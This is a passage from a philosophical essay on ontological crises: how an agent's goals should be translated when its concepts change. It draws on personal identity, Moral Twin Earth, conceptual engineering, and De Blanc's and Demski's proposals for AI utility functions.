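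People agree almost perfectly about which table today is the one they ate at yesterday, so they must be tracking something. It could plausibly be reduced to a continuous process in which a thing's parts change only a few at a time. Parfit tests how much this continuity matters by imagining a patient whose brain cells all have a fatal defect. Surgeons could replace the brain in a hundred operations, each time removing one part and inserting its duplicate, or they could remove all the parts before inserting all the duplicates. On the proposed reduction, only the gradual method preserves physical continuity. Parfit doubts that the order of removals and insertions could matter so much. Someone who agrees has a reason to stop valuing physical continuity, but that reason concerns what people turned out to be tracking, not whether it is fundamental.

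Parfit also has a reason to treat pain differently from personal identity. If a strange creature wriggles after an injury, he thinks it could really be in agony or really feel nothing, even for someone who knows all about its nerves and behaviour. But if a traveller knows exactly how seasickness feels, whether to call it pain is only a question about words. He thinks questions about identity are of this second kind. Wei Dai's warning therefore has most force for people who think that facts about pain, too, are partly a matter of how we describe the brain.

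Yudkowsky raised a further difficulty that he admitted confused him. He thought the question concerned what he should expect as well as what he should want, since after stepping into the machine he would either see the next moment or see nothing. Wei Dai suggested setting aside expectations about oneself by asking about other people. Yudkowsky replied that he cared about what other people see happen to them, which raises the same question. Wei Dai said the answer might depend on how Yudkowsky's utility function defined "people". If people were basic ingredients of reality, there would be a single correct answer about what someone sees after stepping into the machine. Our everyday models treat people as basic, which may be why we expect a single answer.

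Wei Dai advised keeping every apparent value until we understand ontological crises better, because a person who wrongly discards one may live without it for so long that they can't recover it. Following this advice does little harm while nobody has such a machine, but it would do more harm to someone with a fatal illness and a working one.

### What people's reactions show

Nearly all of these arguments appeal to how people react to imaginary cases. One commenter on Wei Dai's post doubted that people value physical continuity at all, since viewers of *Star Trek* accept its teleporters calmly. Carl Shulman replied that viewers see what looks like instant travel. He thought they would react very differently if the teleporter slowly burned the crew to ashes and then grew copies of them in a vat.

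In *What Matters in Psychological Continuity?*, Greene and Sullivan describe a bias that may affect such reactions. In a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, a twenty-year-old has a disease that will cause death within five years. A treatment would give them about sixty more years and a better life overall, but would erase all their memories and radically change their character and values. McMahan expects most people to be at least sceptical about taking it. Greene and Sullivan compare this with an eighteen-year-old from a working-class family who receives a full scholarship to an elite university far from home. Over the next five years, the university will permanently reshape the student's personality, desires and values, but hardly anyone would think of that as similar to dying.

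They connect the difference to experimental research by Kevin Tobia, Nina Strohminger and others, which found that people tend to identify with moral and social changes for the better and dissociate themselves from changes for the worse. If someone's judgement about who survives depends on whether they like the result, it is poor evidence about what "the same person" refers to. The two stories are not a clean test, though, because only the patient forgets everything. A better comparison would keep the memory loss the same and vary only whether the new character was admirable.

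Even a clearly biased judgment about the referent might reveal something about a person's goal. Someone who would gladly become kinder but would regard becoming cruel as a kind of death may be mistaken about the metaphysics and still accurately report what they want. Hummel argues that practical concerns contaminate people's intuitions about transplants. That is a problem for a theory of identity, but less of a problem for someone trying to find out what their own practical concerns are.

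Greene and Sullivan also mention studies of Tibetan Buddhist monastics by Shaun Nichols, Jay Garfield and their colleagues. The monastics denied that any self continues through time, yet they showed clear signs of concern for their own futures, including fear of death. This fits equally well with Johnston's view that ordinary concern never rested on a theory and Parfit's view that people who had given up the theory might still feel as if it were true. Either way, it suggests that a change in someone's world model may leave their strongest goals almost untouched, at least for a while.

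### Other people and the promises made to them

People also have goals about others. In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir (2024) points out that he wants his friends and family themselves to be happy, not just people with their characteristics. On Parfit's view, Weir should care that someone continues their mental lives but be indifferent about whether that person is really them. Weir finds this deeply counterintuitive. Parfit was uneasy about it too. He hoped his view would weaken selfishness and the fear of death, but he ended his 1971 paper by asking whether it would also weaken love and loyalty toward other people.

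Promises are an easier case because they have a fairly clear purpose, which is to let someone else rely on what will happen. Suppose Ruth borrows £1,000 from a neighbour, promises to repay it, and then divides into two people who both remember making the promise. Parfit says people in this position could make q-promises and be q-responsible for what the original person did, but he doesn't say how much each would owe.

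If a promise binds only someone identical with the person who made it, neither of them owes anything, and people could escape debts through surgery. If each of them inherits the whole promise separately, the neighbour receives £2,000. It seems fairest to hold them jointly responsible for the promised sum. The neighbour can then ask either one for the money until someone has paid, and whoever pays can ask the other for half.

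Other promises would pass on differently. If Ruth had promised to keep a secret, both successors would have to keep it, because either one could reveal it. If she had promised to feed the neighbour's cat, one of them could do it alone. She might try to decide beforehand which one would do it. But Parfit notes that a man torn between duty and desire couldn't solve his problem by intending that one successor do his duty and the other do as he likes. The successor assigned the duty would face the same dilemma.

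The person who receives a promise could also divide. If the neighbour did, Ruth could repay £500 to each of the resulting people. If she had promised the neighbour her only piano, both would have an equal claim to something they couldn't usefully share, and she would have to ask them to settle it between themselves. One of Wei Dai's commenters valued continuity partly because it would be a pity to make lunch plans with someone and find that the plans had no effect on what they did later. A lunch invitation would be easier to honour after a division than the promise of the piano, because both people would remember it and the host would only need to seat one more guest.

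## Which component a translation should preserve

A host can honour a lunch invitation after the guest divides because everyone knows what lunch invitations are for. Most goals don't come with a statement of their purpose, so an agent that can't keep both the role and the referent needs some other way to decide. Four rules have serious support:

1. Keep the role. Always use the role-preserving translation.
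2. Keep the referent. Always use the referent-preserving translation.
3. Let the role pick a referent. Find out what actually filled the role when the agent adopted the goal, and keep to that thing from then on.
4. Keep the reason. Find out why the agent cared about the old object, and apply the old utilities to whatever that reason supports now.

A fifth position is that no rule is uniquely correct, so an agent could reasonably translate the same goal in more than one way.

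The table applies the four rules to the chemist who thought caloric made warmth good, the agent choosing between a 10-kilogram lump at rest and a fast-moving 8-kilogram one, the volunteer who feeds stray cats that turn out to be robots, and the man who can have one or both halves of his brain transplanted.

| Rule | Caloric | Mass | Robot cats | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the role | Light fires, if flowing from hot to cold matters more than being a fluid | Depends which parts of the role matter most | Feed the robots or other hungry strays, depending which parts matter most | Double transplant |
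| Keep the referent | Nothing left to pursue | No ranking | Care about the robots' welfare, if they have any | Single transplant |
| Let the role pick a referent | Light fires, on the same condition | No ranking | Same as keeping the referent | No answer |
| Keep the reason | Light fires, if the chemist first loved warmth | Depends what the mass was for | Stop putting out food, if the aim was to prevent hunger | Depends why he wanted to survive |

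### Moral Twin Earth

In Putnam's Twin Earth case, two people's word "water" has the same role, but they are talking about different liquids. In 1991 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons constructed a similar case with moral words and argued for the opposite verdict. They were arguing against Richard Boyd's causal theory, which *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* (2024) sets out. According to Boyd, a word refers to a property if people's dealings with that property tend, over time, to make what they say with the word truer of it. "Good" might then refer to a cluster of things that meet human needs, such as friendship, health and control over one's own life.

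The people of Moral Twin Earth use "right" much as we do. They use it to reason about well-being, usually do what they call right, and feel guilty when they do what they call wrong. But a different property regulates their use of the word. Suppose that our use is regulated by producing the most happiness, and theirs by following principles that one could will as universal laws. An Earthling says it is right to kill one innocent person to save many, and a Twin Earthling says it isn't. If Boyd's theory assigns the two words different referents, both speakers could be correct. Horgan and Timmons think the two obviously disagree, which seems to require a common subject. The two words share a role in guiding action, even if their referents differ.

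*One-Person Moral Twin Earth Cases* (Sinhababu, 2018) makes a related argument without a second planet. If we know that H2O regulates our concept of water, we can conclude that water is H2O. But we can't conclude what is right just from knowing what regulates our moral concepts. For example, a villager who wants to do what is right might discover that the village has always called an action "right" when it helped keep the elders in power. The villager would probably decide that the village had been wrong about morality. If the causal theory were correct and the villager kept the referent, the goal would always have been to help keep the elders in power.

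The same difficulty can arise within one person's reasoning. Paul Boghossian imagines Peter, who moves from Earth to Twin Earth without noticing. He sees a lake there, remembers one on Earth, and concludes that there is water in both. On a causal theory, his word "water" means different things in the two premises, so he has made a logical mistake that he could not discover by reflection. *The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* replaces Peter with Simon and "water" with "ought". Someone in Simon's position could spend years trying to do what he ought to do, and a causal theory would imply that his goal had changed during that time. It seems more natural to say that he was asking himself the same question throughout.

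In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen replies that Boyd's theory includes a condition its critics overlook. A community's word refers to moral goodness only if at least some of its members are fairly good at finding out about moral goodness. If both communities reason about morality for a long time without bias and their uses of "good" converge, Boyd can agree that they were talking about the same property from the start. If their uses never converge even then, the communities must differ in the role of the word, their starting beliefs or the reliability of their methods. Väyrynen argues that in that case it is no longer clear that they share a subject.

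Väyrynen's reply weakens the claim that a shared role guarantees a shared subject, but it is less useful to an agent that has to act before anyone knows whether the communities will converge. Boyd also allows that if two communities moved towards incommensurable ways of flourishing, "good" might partially refer to each. Someone who wanted to do good would then be in the same position as the agent that wanted mass.

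Even a correct theory of reference might not settle what an agent should do. Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, calls two concepts "conflicting alternatives" if they have the same normative role but ascribe different properties. Some philosophers deny that such pairs are possible, because they think the role fixes the referent. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that this view does not help secure an ambitious form of realism about what we ought to do. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual*, imagines a visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows which actions are right in our sense and which are right in theirs. The visitor still has to decide which kind of knowledge to consult. Similarly, an agent that learned exactly what its goal concept referred to could still wonder whether to pursue that referent.

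The argument from Moral Twin Earth also applies only to concepts used mainly to guide action. If people on another planet used "cat" for a kind of robot, we wouldn't think they disagreed with us about cats. The argument therefore gives the volunteer some reason to keep the role of "well" in "I want the cats to fare well", but no reason to keep the role of "cats".

### Keeping the referent

The basic argument for keeping the referent is that most goals concern the world, and an agent can preserve a goal's role while pursuing the wrong thing. Suppose a father wants his daughter to be safe. He recognises her by her face, her voice and the jokes they share. Then he learns that an actress has trained herself to imitate his daughter so well that he couldn't tell them apart. Both women fit his way of recognising her, but he still wants his daughter to be safe, and protecting the actress instead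 wouldn't achieve that. He was using the face, voice and jokes to identify his daughter, and he has learned that they are less reliable than he thought.

Keeping a role too strictly can also destroy goals that would survive with a small correction. In *Neither Presentism nor Eternalism* (2019), the physicist Carlo Rovelli describes a tribe whose concept of north includes the high mountains to their north. When they learn that the land to the north is flat in other regions, they would have to give up the concept if they insisted on keeping it exactly as it was, but they could instead drop the mountains from it. A traveller from the tribe who wants to go north would surely prefer to drop the mountains, since that preserves the goal.

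Rovelli's other example is "up". People who believed the earth was flat thought "up" was the same direction everywhere, but "up" in Sydney points to a different star than "up" in London. Someone who wanted to fly straight up from Sydney could keep that goal, because "up" there had referred to the local direction. But if a priest wanted every temple in the world to point in the one upward direction, no such direction exists. The priest could have each temple point away from the ground or have them all point to the same star, and knowing what people called "up" in each place wouldn't settle which to choose.

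Division is the hardest of the four cases for the rule of always keeping the referent. Under this rule, the man accepts a 40% chance that nobody will continue his mental life, because the two people who would continue it after the double transplant don't count as him. That could be a reasonable choice for someone who cares about identity in particular, but it is harder to defend as a requirement on everyone who says "I want to survive".

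### Letting the role pick a referent

The third rule is a compromise in which a concept's role first picks out a thing, and the agent's goal then stays with that thing. The father's concept of his daughter picked out one particular girl, and his goal stays with her even if someone else comes to fit the concept as well. The first half of the rule resembles the theory of moral language in Jackson and Pettit's *Moral Functionalism*. On their account, an action is right if it has the property that plays the role of rightness in "folk morality", the everyday theory people use to make moral judgements.

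This rule handles Twin Earth well. If Oscar later travels there, he still wants H2O, even though XYZ fills the lakes. But the rule doesn't avoid the problem of Moral Twin Earth. Väyrynen notes that Horgan and Timmons later extended their argument to moral functionalism. If folk morality on the two planets picked out different properties, the Earthling and the Twin Earthling would again be talking past each other.

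A more practical difficulty is that some goals should follow the role, even when something else comes to fill it. When a new president takes office, a guard assigned to the president should start protecting the new one, while an old friend of the former president should keep visiting the same person. Before the election, both could say "I want the president to be safe" and mean the same person, so the referent alone doesn't distinguish their goals. A health officer who wants to fight the main cause of death in a city has a goal like the guard's. In 1850 that cause might have been cholera, but an officer whose goal stayed fixed on cholera would keep fighting it even after it had disappeared from the city.

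The rule also fails when several things have filled the role together. For the man who might divide, identity and mental continuity have always coincided, so his past use of "me" refers to both. The rule therefore doesn't tell him which to preserve if division separates them.

### Keeping the reason

The guard and the friend care about the president for different reasons. Likewise, one person wanted to do something for Gödel because he had proved a theorem, and another because he was their friend. The fourth rule explains why the role seemed more important in some of these cases and the referent in others.

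However, some attachments don't rest on a reason of this kind. A grandmother may be able to list what she likes about her grandson, but she wouldn't transfer her love to another boy who was funnier and more affectionate. If she has a reason, it is that he is her grandson, and that reason refers to him, so preserving it means preserving the referent.

An agent may also be able to describe its reason at several levels. The volunteer should stop putting out food if the reason was that cats were hungry, and should perhaps feed foxes if the reason was that animals were suffering. If the reason was that it was pleasant to have creatures waiting at the gate, the robots are as good as cats. The volunteer may never have considered which of these reasons mattered most.

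Reasons also contain concepts, and a later discovery could overturn those too. If the volunteer cares about suffering and then learns something surprising about what suffering is, that concept will need translating too. This needn't lead to an endless regress, because the volunteer can start from the nearest reason that the discovery left intact. Learning that cats are robots, for example, taught the volunteer nothing about what suffering is in foxes or people, so the volunteer can still start from a concern for suffering. This works less well after a discovery that affects nearly every concept, as losing faith in God may do.

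### When a revised concept changes the subject

Philosophers have a parallel debate about conceptual engineering, the deliberate revision of concepts. Rudolf Carnap thought that philosophers should replace defective everyday concepts with more exact ones. P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that an exact scientific substitute doesn't help someone who is puzzled about an everyday concept, and that to offer one is "to change the subject". McPherson and Plunkett (2024) describe this as a worry about an objectionable "break" in topic.

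*Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering* (Belleri, 2021) gives the example of Erika, who asks whether free will is compatible with determinism. At first she takes "free will" to mean the capacity to do otherwise. She then decides that the term fits people's judgements better if it means being the sole source of one's actions, and answers yes. A critic could say that she has answered a different question. A similar change in a goal can hurt people. If lawmakers who want to punish only those who acted of their own free will adopt Erika's new definition, they may punish people they would have excused under the old one.

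Herman Cappelen answers the objection by arguing that topics are broader than meanings. If one speaker calls Serena strong for a tennis player and another calls her strong for a celebrity, we can report that both said she is strong, so they were discussing the same topic. Belleri argues that such reports are too unstable to settle whether speakers share a topic. For example, the United Nations defines torture as inflicting severe suffering, physical or mental, for purposes such as obtaining information. Belleri contrasts this with a definition from the US Department of Justice that required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a bodily function. If a prisoner's organs failed, people using either definition could report that the prisoner was tortured. In one sense they would be saying the same thing, but a journalist might have good reason to insist that they weren't.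 Even if the topic stayed the same, a minister whose goal was to end torture could reach it much sooner under the American definition, while some people were still being tortured under the UN definition.

Others appeal to what a concept is for. Sally Haslanger points out that the concept of a family now includes groups it used to exclude, but argues that its function is still to help people keep track of domestic life, including intimacy, raising children and sharing property. Belleri replies that we could describe the function more narrowly. On that description, people used the concept until the late twentieth century to track domestic life within a system centred on marriage between men and women, and now use it to track domestic life under different rules. Whether the function has survived depends on which description we choose. The volunteer's reasons raised the same problem. A housing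 charity set up long ago to help families would have to decide whether its founders cared about marriage or about children having somewhere to live.

In *How Not to Change the Subject*, Haslanger (2020) finds these debates confusing because the participants start with very different accounts of the matter. Kocurek, in *What Topic Continuity Problem?*, tries to avoid this confusion by distinguishing a conceptual tool from its role, which is the purpose it serves. Someone might use the concept of water to track whatever fills the lakes and oceans, or to track H2O even if the lakes turned out to contain something else. Whether replacing the tool preserves the topic depends on the tool's role and the question people were asking. Kocurek also distinguishes factual questions, such as what the weather is like, from practical ones, such as what to do with the leftovers. An agent translating a goal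 mainly has a practical question. Feeding the foxes answers the volunteer's question if it was how to keep animals from going hungry tonight, but not if it was what to do for the creatures at the gate.

Belleri proposes that people can decide at the start of an inquiry whether to allow changes of meaning. Someone who sets a goal could do the same. A collector could leave a museum money to buy "jade, meaning nephrite only" or "jade, as experts come to understand it". This is good advice, but it only helps a collector who foresees that "jade" might turn out to name more than one mineral.

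### Whether one translation is correct

Perhaps these difficulties persist because there is no single correct translation. On Arbital, Yudkowsky compares three people who learn that warmth consists of moving particles. The first is confused and wants to reconcile the discovery with a love of warmth. The second has erased every feeling about warmth. The third cares about the moving particles as people used to care about warmth. The second and third are equally consistent, since neither would want to change how they value anything. So the confused person can't choose between them on consistency alone.

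Yudkowsky still recommends keeping the concern for warmth. He appeals to the confused person's sense that it isn't very sensible to end up valuing nothing. He admits that this relies on a notion of what people should do, which may itself need a rescue, and replies that the rescued notion would support the same advice. His position is self-consistent, but so is that of the person who no longer cares. A better reason for caution is that people can't erase their feelings. Someone who has decided in theory not to care about warmth still enjoys a fire and may change their mind. An agent that could rewrite its own code might lose the chance to reconsider.

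People who begin with nearly the same values can translate them differently. In *Science-informed normativity* (2022), Richard Ngo imagines two people who follow a rule against coercion. Both come to see the mind as a collection of parts that can put pressure on one another, for example through guilt. One restricts the rule to coercing other people and keeps forcing himself to do his duty. The other decides that coercion inside a mind is also bad and gives the moral part of himself less control. Ngo doubts there is a unique reasonable answer. It would be hard to say which of them misunderstood the original rule, since neither thought of himself as having parts when he adopted it.

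Some changes leave less room for choosing between translations. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an interview about how AI systems could extend their concepts to new situations, Armstrong contrasts a car painted a slightly different colour, which has one obvious classification, with extreme changes of ontology, where it may not be clear what to do. Even a goal with several acceptable translations can have unacceptable ones. A translation that made the agent that wanted as much mass as possible choose the fast 6-kilogram lump over the 12-kilogram lump at rest would be unreasonable, because the second lump has more mass on either reading.

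Yudkowsky's test of what someone would value if they had always known the truth can narrow the choice further. It works well for the chemist's goal but less well for mass, because a person raised on relativity would probably not have set a goal of collecting "mass" without saying which kind. For the volunteer, the answer depends on what else we imagine. An adult who knew the strays were robots would be unlikely to feed them, but a child who grew up with one might love it anyway, as children love toys. In the division case, someone raised among people who divided every spring might find the man's hesitation puzzling. But the man, like someone who lost their faith at forty, may see no reason to adopt the goals of a person with a different upbringing.

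### The agent's standard and its designer's

So far the agent has been translating its own goal, but many agents act on goals that someone else gave them. The executor of a will should care what the dead person meant by "jade", even if the executor has always used the word differently. When an engineer gives a machine a goal, the engineer's concept and the machine's may differ in the same way. The machine might perfectly preserve the role of "diamond" in its own calculations and still produce something the engineer didn't want.

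The designer's reason for giving a machine its goal seems to be the right standard for most machines, as it was for the one whose builder wanted less disease and blamed witches for it. It is a poor standard for people. Parents who raise a child to serve God have in a sense given the child a goal, but a grown child who loses faith doesn't have to adopt the translation the parents would have chosen.

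Arbital discusses how a superintelligent adviser should work out what someone would want if they knew more. The adviser could preserve the person's explicit moral theories unless that required an enormous stretch, distrust theories that came from fragile reasoning, or set all such theories aside and start from basic feelings. One argument Yudkowsky gives for the first option is that someone who believes in private property would hardly feel helped if the adviser threw away a cherished theory that contained no factual mistake. The opposing argument is that most explicit moral theories are incoherent or evil, so an adviser who preserved everyone's would end up with a mess. Both arguments concern how to serve a person well, and neither depends on what the person's words refer to.

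De Blanc suggests that programmers could choose the standard in advance. Before switching the machine on, they would write the utility function for one ontology they understood and use a fixed procedure to translate it into every other ontology the machine might adopt. This requires them to know the range of possible ontologies. But as *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out, an AI agent's world model is learned during training, not crafted by engineers.

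The same work describes how an observer could infer parts of such a model from the agent's behaviour. The observer makes small changes to the agent's environment, such as fixing a variable at some value, flipping it or hiding it from the agent, and records how the agent responds. If the agent's choices always score within δ of the best possible, then for almost all environments of a certain class, its responses determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. The model's error shrinks to zero as δ does.

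This would help a designer see how a machine now represents diamonds, but the technique assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function, which is part of what the designer needs to check after a change of ontology. The designer can infer a belief from a choice only by assuming a goal. For example, a medical system that prefers one treatment to another may want to cure patients and believe that the first treatment works better, or it may want to empty beds and believe that the first treatment sends patients home sooner.

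### Ways to avoid the choice

Since no rule settles every case, it would help to build agents whose goals never need translating. A goal about the agent's own perceptions might qualify, but De Blanc considered and rejected that approach. In a related idea, *Unintended Consequences* (2026), which models how agents revise their beliefs about causes, treats utility as a variable in the agent's model. It suggests that assuming the agent can always observe its utility may be reasonable, though not necessary.

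The assumption that an agent observes its own utility is sensible for a payoff such as cash in hand, but it doesn't fit the treasurer who had 10 kilograms of false gold in the vault. Either the treasurer could somehow observe how much of the metal was real, or the observed utility measured only how rich the vault seemed. An agent that always knows its own utility can't be mistaken about whether it has succeeded, so it can't have many of the goals that people care about most. For example, parents who want their children to flourish after the parents die will never observe whether that happens.

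Goals about perceptions aren't completely safe from a crisis either, because somebody can replace an agent's sensors. De Blanc lists this as an unsolved problem for his own method. If an agent wants a particular pattern of signals from a camera and somebody replaces the camera with a microphone, the agent will have to decide which sounds are as good as the old pictures.

Another possibility is an agent that always keeps its first ontology. It would describe every new discovery as a complicated arrangement of the things it already believed in, so its utility function would always apply. The machine that explained quantum physics by imagining an enormous classical computer was one such agent. A milder example would be an airline's route planner that could represent the earth only as a flat map. It could still predict flight times if it added enough rules about planes speeding up near the top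 of the map. But if its goal was to make routes as short as possible, it would measure them on the map and send planes from London to Los Angeles along the map's straight line, which is about a thousand kilometres longer than the shortest route.

The planner keeps its goal well defined but loses the connection between the goal and real distances. It may also become a worse learner, since some regularities are very hard to find in the wrong terms. De Blanc thinks that an agent with a fixed ontology wouldn't be very powerful. He mentions an alternative in which the agent has a single large model, only some states have utilities, and the agent extends these to the rest. Such an agent would never have to change models, but the designer of its method for extending utilities would still have to decide whether the look-alike from the northern valley should count as gold.

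Abram Demski makes a more radical proposal in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He rejects the assumption that an agent's preferences must be a function of complete physical descriptions of the universe. On that assumption, an agent that cares about beauty needs a utility function that can find beauty in a list of facts about quarks, and every new theory of physics changes the kind of list it has to search. Demski starts instead with events, meaning anything the agent can think of as happening, such as "the room is warm". He borrows a framework from Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker in which the agent gives each event a probability P and a desirability U. The values have to fit together. If A and B can't both happen, then

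U(A or B) = (P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

A complete description of a world would be an event that leaves nothing out, but such events need not exist. Tables and quarks have equal standing because the agent infers both from experience. An agent that learns about particles can therefore keep valuing "the room is warm" without first defining warmth in terms of particles.

Demski also uses the framework for preferences that depend on an unlimited future. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that checked a complete history day by day would run forever if the agent never pressed the button. But to make a decision, the agent needs only the probability that it will ever press the button. If it thinks this probability is 90% after waiting today, waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Pressing now is worth 10, so it presses.

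The proposal makes some crises less severe, because in this framework every event with a probability above zero has a desirability. A believer who had allowed even a small chance that God doesn't exist would already have a value for "I help a stranger and there is no God", and could use it after losing faith. The main difficulty is with events that the agent had never thought of.

Suppose the prospector values finding a kilogram of metal that passes the old tests at 1 and finding nothing at 0, then learns that 90% of such finds are gold and 10% are the look-alike. If a kilogram of gold is worth a and the same amount of the look-alike is worth b, the formula requires 0.9a + 0.1b = 1. Someone who keeps the role can set both a and b to 1, while someone who keeps the referent can set b to 0 and a to about 1.11. Both valuations are coherent, but the two people still disagree about whether to dig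 in the north or the south.

A reviewer of Demski's post on LessWrong agrees that the problem of ontology is real, but thinks this framework only hints at a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their desirability. Demski hopes that logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to claims not yet proved or refuted, could supply some of this. It would let an agent revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit through a series of bets. But neither of the two prospectors can be exploited merely because of how they value the look-alike, so they couldn't use that requirement to decide where to dig.
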